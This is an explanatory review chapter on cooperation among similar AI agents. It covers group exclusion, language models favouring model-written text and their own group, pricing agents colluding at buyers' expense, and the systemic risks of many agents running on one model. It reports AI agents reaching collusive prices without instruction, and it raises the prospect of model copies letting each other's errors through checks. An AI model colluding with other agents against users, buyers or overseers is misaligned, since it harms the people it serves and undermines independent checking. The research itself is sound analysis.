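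## Cooperation among similar agents at the expense of others

An agent that defects on everyone it doesn't recognise is safer from impostors, but it also defects on agents that would have cooperated. Similarity-based cooperation depends on defecting on dissimilar agents, because others would have no reason to resemble an agent that cooperated regardless of similarity.

### What a minority loses

Suppose 80% of the agents in a population belong to one group and 20% to another. Every agent cooperates with its own group and defects against the other. The agents meet at random and play the one-shot dilemma with G = 2. A majority agent gets 2 in the 80% of games it plays against its own group and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.8. A minority agent averages 1.2. The table compares this with other ways the population might behave.

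| | Majority agent | Minority agent | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone defects** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Each group cooperates only with itself** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| **The minority cooperates with everyone, the majority only with itself** | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.84 |
| **Everyone cooperates** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the rule, a minority agent earns 0.8 less per game than it would under universal cooperation, and a majority agent earns 0.2 less. Both groups earn more than they would under universal defection. Whether the rule harms the minority therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Either way, the minority earns less than the majority, which matters if users abandon lower-earning agents. If each group's share changed in proportion to its average payoff, the minority would shrink from 20% of the population to 14% after one round of changes and 9% after two.

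If the minority's members cooperate with everyone while the majority still excludes them, they average only 0.4, less than if everyone defected. When each group cooperates only with its own members, a group with share s averages 1 + (G − 1)s, so a higher G widens the gap between the groups. With G = 5, the majority gets 4.2 and the minority 1.8.

In this example, outsiders lose because nobody in the majority cooperates with them. An agent might also favour its own kind where there is no dilemma, for instance by choosing a supplier because its advertisement resembles the agent's own writing. Or similar agents might collude to gain at the expense of users or third parties. An agent can do any one of these things without the others.

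Outsiders can even benefit when similar agents cooperate. In the earlier public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, Alice and Bob have reason to contribute, but Carol does not. Carol ends up with 2 units, while Alice and Bob get 1 each.

### How exclusion can evolve

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, simulated agents that could help their own group, other groups, both or neither. The agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each had one of four colours, which marked its group, and separate rules for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and neighbours of other colours.

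Each period, one new agent with random traits arrived, and neighbours then played a one-shot dilemma. Each agent started the period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowered this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving a neighbour's help raised it by 3, which corresponds to G = 3. Offspring took an empty square next to their parent and inherited its colour and rules, with a 0.5% chance of mutation for each trait. Finally, each agent had a 10% chance of dying.

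Over the last 100 periods of ten 2,000-period runs, 76% of agents helped only their own colour, and 88% of choices were consistent with that strategy. Without selection, each of the four strategies would have made up about 25% of the population.

As in other tag models, an agent could share its neighbours' colour and help nobody. But neighbours of the same colour were often relatives with the same rules. Where two colours met, an agent that helped only its own colour could take help from a neighbour of the other colour that helped everyone, and give nothing back.

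In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) found that more cooperation evolved when the groups were removed from the model. Small changes to where offspring could live also greatly affected how often ethnocentrism appeared. Bausch concluded that ethnocentrism depended on agents being very likely to interact with close relatives. The original model therefore shows that exclusion can evolve along with cooperation, but not that cooperation needs exclusion. The model also applies only loosely to AI agents, which may interact with strangers from anywhere, unless copies of one AI model interact mostly with each other.

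### Whether language models favour their own kind

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a language model. They asked the models to recommend one of the two, without telling them who had written which. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. They also asked people to choose. The table shows how often each group chose the model's text.

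| | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| **Papers** | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| **Films** | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If the models' texts were better, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. Quality does not easily explain the gap between models and people for products, but the human comparison is small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each kind of item. The models tested are also old by now. They preferred text by other models as well as their own, which suggests that they favor a shared writing style more than they favor copies of themselves. The earlier finding that models give higher marks to answers from models similar to themselves is closer to a preference based on similarity.

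In other experiments, researchers tell the models who belongs to which group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where more for one meant less for the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but not when the researchers said that the other group was human.

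Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whose mistakes models copy. Twelve models with publicly available weights answered questions after seeing seven others all give the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the seven had no group label, and 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants. The rate for humans was 11.8%, too close to the unlabelled rate to count as a difference. The models switched much less often when the seven were labelled as a different model family (6.9%) or given an arbitrary colour name (4.2%). When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the unlabelled rate fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

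A shared group label may matter less when agents must give something up to favour their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies of eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When the agents could not keep any points, twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favoured their own group, typically giving its member about 6 points more. The difference fell to about 2 points when they could keep points for themselves.

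Seeing how their groups behaved then had a larger effect on the agents. After ten rounds of play, favouritism rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the OpenAI models, and it extended to strangers with the same label. Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents showed almost no favouritism when the invented history had their group treating both sides equally, and they favoured the other side when their group had done so.

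Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after real play. They might still become biased, since Astra responded strongly to an invented history in which the groups were polarised.

An arbitrary group name gives no information about how its members make decisions, so these experiments do not test the correlation reason. Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself is a closer test, but the results are inconsistent. In one of Long and Teplica's comparisons, GPT-4o was instructed to prioritise collective welfare and Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to prioritise its own payoff. When each was told that it was playing itself, Claude contributed 3.9 points more per round and GPT-4o contributed 2 points less, opposite changes that a general loyalty to copies would not produce.

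### Collusion between pricing agents

In a pricing game, sellers "cooperate" by keeping prices high at buyers' expense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market of four sellers in which the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit is 2.05. Under this market's demand formula, raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 earns the sellers a combined 0.48 more per period and costs buyers about 0.66.

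Language models can reach high prices without any instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 periods and ended up above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on the wording of the prompt. This also happened when the two sellers used different pricing algorithms, so the agents did not have to be identical.

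*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied several kinds of similarity separately. Two agents that used the same model and pursued long-run profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% if one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm reduced the increase to between 2 and 8%, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%. Having the same goals and information therefore mattered more than having models of the same size.

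Lee compared markets in which all four sellers used the same model with markets that mixed inexpensive models from four companies. Each kind of market ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the sellers could not communicate. Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the highest profit the sellers could earn together. Collusion averaged 79% in markets with only Claude, 72% with only Gemini, 24% with only DeepSeek and −15% with only GPT. Buyers did not benefit from the low profits in the GPT markets, where the average price of 2.62 was so high that the sellers lost customers.

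| Models in the mixed market | Average of their same-model markets | Mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 48% | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 52% | 33% |
| Gemini and GPT | 29% | 35% |
| Claude and GPT | 32% | −4% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 4% | −11% |
| All four | 40% | 2% |

Overall, mixed markets averaged 31% and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with all four models had the largest drop, but that drop is also uncertain after a correction for testing seven mixtures. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) found no reliable difference between same-model and mixed pairs in a market where sellers choose quantities.

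A shared model did not make prices more likely to settle. Prices settled in 19 of 20 markets with only Gemini, 19 of 20 with only Claude, and all 20 that mixed the two, but never in markets with only GPT. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, so copies of either model started from a common price. But in four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of the competitive profit. Sellers with different models divided the gains unequally, because Gemini tended to hold prices up while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more.

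These experiments don't isolate similarity-based cooperation, because the sellers could respond to one another's past prices and nobody told them how similar they were. The one-shot traveler's dilemma described earlier is a better test. In that game, Gemini 3 Flash moved towards the highest price as the stated similarity rose, but the payoffs didn't include the buyers.

If one copy of a model checks another's work, the two might also "cooperate" by letting mistakes through, at the expense of the user who relies on the check. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and recommend safeguards wherever agents receive similarity signals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that many OpenAI agents coordinated during a test in 2026, but they communicated with each other, so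 the episode does not isolate the effect of similarity.

### People as dissimilar parties

A person has no policy file that a mediator could compare with an agent's. An agent that relies on a similarity score will therefore either treat a person as dissimilar or have no score to use, and most recent models defect in the one-shot dilemma when they have no score. People cooperate about half the time in typical experiments. With G = 2, a person who cooperates half the time against an agent that always defects averages 0.5, while the agent averages 2. Two such people playing each other would average 1.5 each.

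This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the models in those experiments were told to maximise their own points against another agent. They may behave differently when they know they are dealing with a person. Wang and colleagues found no bias against recipients described as human, and Soffer and colleagues found no clear penalty for human opinions. However, Laurito and colleagues found that models preferred model-written text when the writers were not identified. A model could therefore treat people fairly when it knows they are human and still put them at a disadvantage because of how they write.

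People can avoid some of this disadvantage by having an agent act or write for them. Laurito and colleagues call the cost a "gate tax". It falls on people who pay for a good model only to avoid discrimination, while those who can't or won't pay lose opportunities. In the two-group example, someone who replaces a minority agent with a majority one gains 0.6 per game, so the provider of the majority's model could charge almost that much for access. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative scenario in which AI-run businesses come to trade mainly with each other and people gradually lose their place in the economy.

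### Can outsiders join by changing their conduct?

Exclusion would be less troubling if similarity depended on conduct, because outsiders could choose to become similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* defines similarity by how two policies make the decision at hand, not by who built them. In the two-group example, every agent is willing to cooperate with agents it considers similar. A score that measured only this willingness would rate the groups as alike, and everyone would get 2. The only agents left out would be those that defect on willing partners.

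Chen's results give this reply some support. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured a member of the other group who had been generous over a member of their own group who had been stingy. The four smallest models still favoured their own group.

But changing its conduct helps an outsider only if the agents it meets can see that conduct and respond to it. A newcomer has no record, and the favouritism in Chen's experiment extended to strangers who shared only a label with the group. Some models also cooperate based on a score from dice or coin tosses.

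An outsider may also have to exclude others in order to join. If the score compares complete policies, a person who cooperates with everyone on principle could lose out for being too lenient, as Alice did when she set her cut-off above Bob's.

The pressure to change also falls mainly on the minority, even if its convention is just as good as the majority's. If the score recognises only each group's own convention, a minority agent that switches alone raises its average payoff from 1.2 to 1.8, while a majority agent that does so lowers its payoff by about as much.

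An open invitation to adopt the sellers' conduct doesn't help buyers, because they don't set prices. Every new seller that accepts it leaves buyers with one fewer place to find a lower price.

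## Uniform or diverse populations of agents

Buyers may suffer when every seller in a market uses the same model. A company that deploys many agents may still want to run them all on one model, because similar agents may work together better. But every agent would then share any fault in that model.

The best evidence that similar models work together better comes from Potter and colleagues. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model with itself. They checked whether the similarity of two models' internal activations predicted how well the pair did in four cooperation games and four creative tasks.

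### Four games of cooperation

In the word-guessing game, one model chose a secret word starting with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and the other had to guess the word. Each pair played one round for every letter of the alphabet. In one round, Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", and GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". When GPT-OSS-20B was paired with itself, it chose "mystery", gave the hint "puzzle" and guessed correctly.

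The other three games lasted five rounds, and the players saw each other's choice and reasoning after each round.

- **Public goods.** Each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put in a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the players split it equally. A player who contributes a dollar loses 35 cents and gives the other player 65 cents, so this is a dilemma with a G of about 1.9.
- **Divide a dollar.** Each player asks for part of a dollar. Both get what they asked for if the total is at most a dollar, and otherwise neither gets anything.
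- **Beauty contest.** Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two thirds of the average of both numbers.

Some models do well with any partner, so Potter and colleagues used a regression that separates each model's general performance from the effect of similarity. The table gives the regression's predictions for the lowest similarity in the experiment (0.106) and the highest (0.92).

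| Game | Least similar | Most similar | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct guesses out of 26** | 9.0 | 14.8 | 66% |
| **Public goods, final assets** | $154 | $197 | 27% |
| **Divide a dollar, total winnings** | $1.52 | $1.87 | 24% |
| **Beauty contest, points out of 500** | 421 | 436 | 4% |

All four increases were statistically significant. They remained so when the researchers measured similarity on different texts, although the effect in divide-a-dollar was about half as large.

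### Less variety in creative work

In the creative tasks, the models wrote a story, a biography of an invented person, a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and a description of the best thing about going on holiday. The two models first brainstormed separately, then each saw both sets of ideas and wrote its own answer.

The researchers collected ten answers for each pair and used another model to count how many were distinct. The predicted number fell from 5.6 for the least similar pair to 2.8 for the most similar for haiku, and from 8 to 7 for biographies. It also fell for holidays, but the small drop for stories could easily be due to chance. Answer quality, as scored by another model, showed no clear trend, so mixing models added variety without making the answers noticeably worse.

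A second measure, which compared each model's answer after the joint brainstorm with what it wrote using only its own ideas, gave a more consistent result. In all four tasks, the two texts were more alike when the partner was similar to the model. A similar partner therefore seems to contribute fewer ideas that the model would not have produced alone.

A company could apply this result by using dissimilar models to generate ideas and similar ones for work that depends on understanding brief messages. Potter and colleagues did not test this.

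### Why similar pairs did better

Two similar models might do well just because they make the same choices. To check this, Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the players' choices in the three games with numerical choices. Activation similarity still predicted success in public goods and divide-a-dollar, but not in the beauty contest.

The main results also held when the researchers controlled for the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge test. In another analysis, they controlled for the difference in the models' size and for whether the models were identical, came from the same family or split text into pieces the same way. Activation similarity predicted both cooperation and variety better than any of these factors.

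Similarity in the first third of the networks' layers had the strongest link with both outcomes. Potter and colleagues suggest that models cooperate better when they share a basic understanding of words and meanings. This explanation fits the word game, since a hint works only if both models associate it with the same word. It is less obvious why this shared understanding would make a model contribute more money.

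These controls do not show that similarity causes cooperation, because the researchers did not vary two models' similarity while keeping everything else the same. For example, overlapping training data could make two models' activations more alike and also give them the same habits in economic games.

The agents also had no similarity score to act on. Potter and colleagues' prompts did not mention similarity, whereas Kundu and colleagues told their agents how similar they were. A player in the last three games might have noticed that its partner's reasoning resembled its own, but these games were repeated, so the player might also have been reciprocating.

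Only the public goods game clearly gives a player a reason to exploit its partner. In the word game, both players want the guess to be right. In the beauty contest, both players score highest if they choose 0, and neither can gain by choosing anything else. The largest effect of similarity therefore appeared in a game where agents have no reason to defect. The experiment is good evidence that similar models understand and anticipate each other better, but much weaker evidence that they resist the temptation to defect.

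### When every agent has the same fault

Similarity can also make agents fail together. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the EU's financial risk monitor, the European Systemic Risk Board. If many banks rely on one model, a flaw or a corrupt data update could make them all fail at once. The usual stress tests may miss this danger because they cover what banks owe each other but not which software they share.

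Shared models could also make markets less stable even when no model malfunctions. If many funds use similar models, bad news may lead them all to sell. Prices then fall, and funds that have borrowed money must sell more to repay it, which pushes prices down further. Cecchetti and colleagues link this "model uniformity" to four of the five sources of systemic risk they consider. They base this on how financial crises work, not on measurements of AI agents. They add that the problem is older than AI, since risk managers learn the same theories and four companies supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems.

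Attackers benefit from uniformity too, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Using models from several companies may not solve this problem. Kundu and colleagues cite work showing that models from different companies are vulnerable to similar attacks.

### How much a second model helps

If two models make unrelated errors, these tend to cancel out when we average their answers. Errors that they share do not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. If N models' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

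(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term, but not the second.

Ross and colleagues asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each response that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain. What was left had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 was shared across the models. By the formula, using two models lowers the variance to about 0.016, and no number of models could bring it below 0.010.

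More capable models had more strongly correlated responses, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could have missed a modest company effect. Still, the result suggests that a firm that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less protection than it expects.

Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. They then gave every model the same commentary, with the false claim that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction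 only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

All three models the researchers tested this way were misled, so a mixture of them would probably have failed too. Giving the agents different sources of information might have helped more than giving them different models.

### An example with one model and two

Suppose a platform supplies agents to many customers. Every month, the agents meet in random pairs and play the dilemma with G = 2. Copies of the same model cooperate and get 2 each, while agents on different models defect and get 1 each. Each model has a 1% chance per month of a fault that stops all its copies. Agents that stop get 0, and the rest play among themselves.

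With one model, the average payoff is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and there is a 1% chance that every agent stops. If half of the agents instead run on a second model with unrelated faults, the average payoff is 1.5 when both models work. When only one works, the average is 1, because half of the agents get 2 and the others get nothing. Across all cases, the average falls to 1.49, but the chance that every agent stops falls to 0.01%.

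Faults may have a common cause, however. If half of one model's faults coincide with a fault in the other model, the chance that every agent stops is 0.5%. The table also includes two models that cooperate with each other.

| Population | Average payoff | Chance that all agents stop |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | 1.98 | 1% |
| **Two models that defect against each other, unrelated faults** | 1.49 | 0.01% |
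| **Two models that defect against each other, half of faults shared** | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| **Two models that cooperate, unrelated faults** | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| **Two models that cooperate, half of faults shared** | 1.98 | 0.5% |

Adding a second model makes a complete stop less likely and a partial one more likely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of agents that stop. If the two models' faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one model fails rises from 1% to 1.99%.

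Whether a platform should use two models that defect against each other depends on how much worse a complete stop is than a partial one. Suppose the platform loses an extra L units per agent in a complete stop, perhaps because customers have no backup. If the models' faults are unrelated, two models are better than one when L is above about 50, which is 25 times what an agent normally earns in a month. If the models share half of their faults, L has to be almost 100.

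The platform could also keep the second model as a small reserve. If a share s of the agents run on the first model, defection between the two models lowers the average payoff per agent by 2s(1 − s)(G − 1) while both models work. With G = 2, this loss is 0.5 for an even split and 0.18 if 90% of the agents use the first model. But a fault in the first model then stops 90% of the agents.

All of this loss comes from the models defecting against each other. A company that owns all the agents can avoid it by instructing them to cooperate, whichever model they run on. But this instruction would not help two models understand each other's hints, which is where Potter and colleagues found the largest benefit of similarity.

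### Alike in some ways and different in others

The example suggests a compromise, in which agents treat each other alike but solve their tasks differently. Researchers have tested some simpler mixtures.

Agents can all run on the same model but have different roles. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such teams over five rounds of discussion. In a coding team, for example, one agent wrote the program and others reviewed its security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The reviewers' scores became more alike from round to round, and in most cases their variance fell to about half or less.

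The coding teams reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But among programs that the reviewers rated as ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds. Different models produced many of the same flaws, so an attacker who learned to exploit one could attack many unrelated programs.

In another test, teams judged job applications. The researchers instructed one agent to favour candidates who fitted stereotypes, and withdrew the instruction after two rounds. By then the bias had spread to the other agents, and it persisted.

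Ganesh and colleagues also gave different roles in a team to models from different families, but found no noticeable benefit. Some coding flaws still became more common, and bias still spread between the agents that judged applications. One likely reason is that the models shared many weaknesses from the start, as other evidence on their errors suggests.

Discussion can also remove differences that the agents did have. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents with the same agents working alone, and found that the groups ended up with more extreme views. In 53 runs, every agent that took a side ended on the same one. A company could preserve the agents' differences by collecting each agent's answer before the agents see one another's, but this would not help with mistakes that they all make independently.

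**Combining language models with ordinary programs.** *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each use a different method to build a portfolio. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, their seemingly separate methods could amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several language models, along with conventional programs that calculate independently of them, so that the calculations still differ even if the language models make the same errors of judgement. It also suggests rerunning the system with a different model family for each group of methods to show how much the results depend on the choice of model.

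**Sharing only the decision to cooperate.** The agents could run on different models but use one small shared program to decide whether to cooperate. The theory of the difference game allows this, because the score has to reflect only how the agents treat each other. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, models from several companies cooperated at high similarity scores, which is also encouraging. However, the experiment did not check whether the models' other mistakes were independent.

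No one seems to have tested this design. A test could train several different models to follow the same policy in the dilemma, then measure how often they cooperate and how often they fail at the same tasks. Potter and colleagues' finding about early layers gives some reason to doubt that the design would work. If agents work well together because they understand words the same way, they may also misread the same instructions, so it could be hard to keep the cooperation without the shared failures.

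A fault in the shared program would also affect every agent, though it need not stop them from doing their other work. In the example, a fault that made every agent defect would lower payoffs from 2 to 1. An attacker could do more damage by making the program recognise the attacker's own agents as similar, because every agent on the platform would then cooperate with them.
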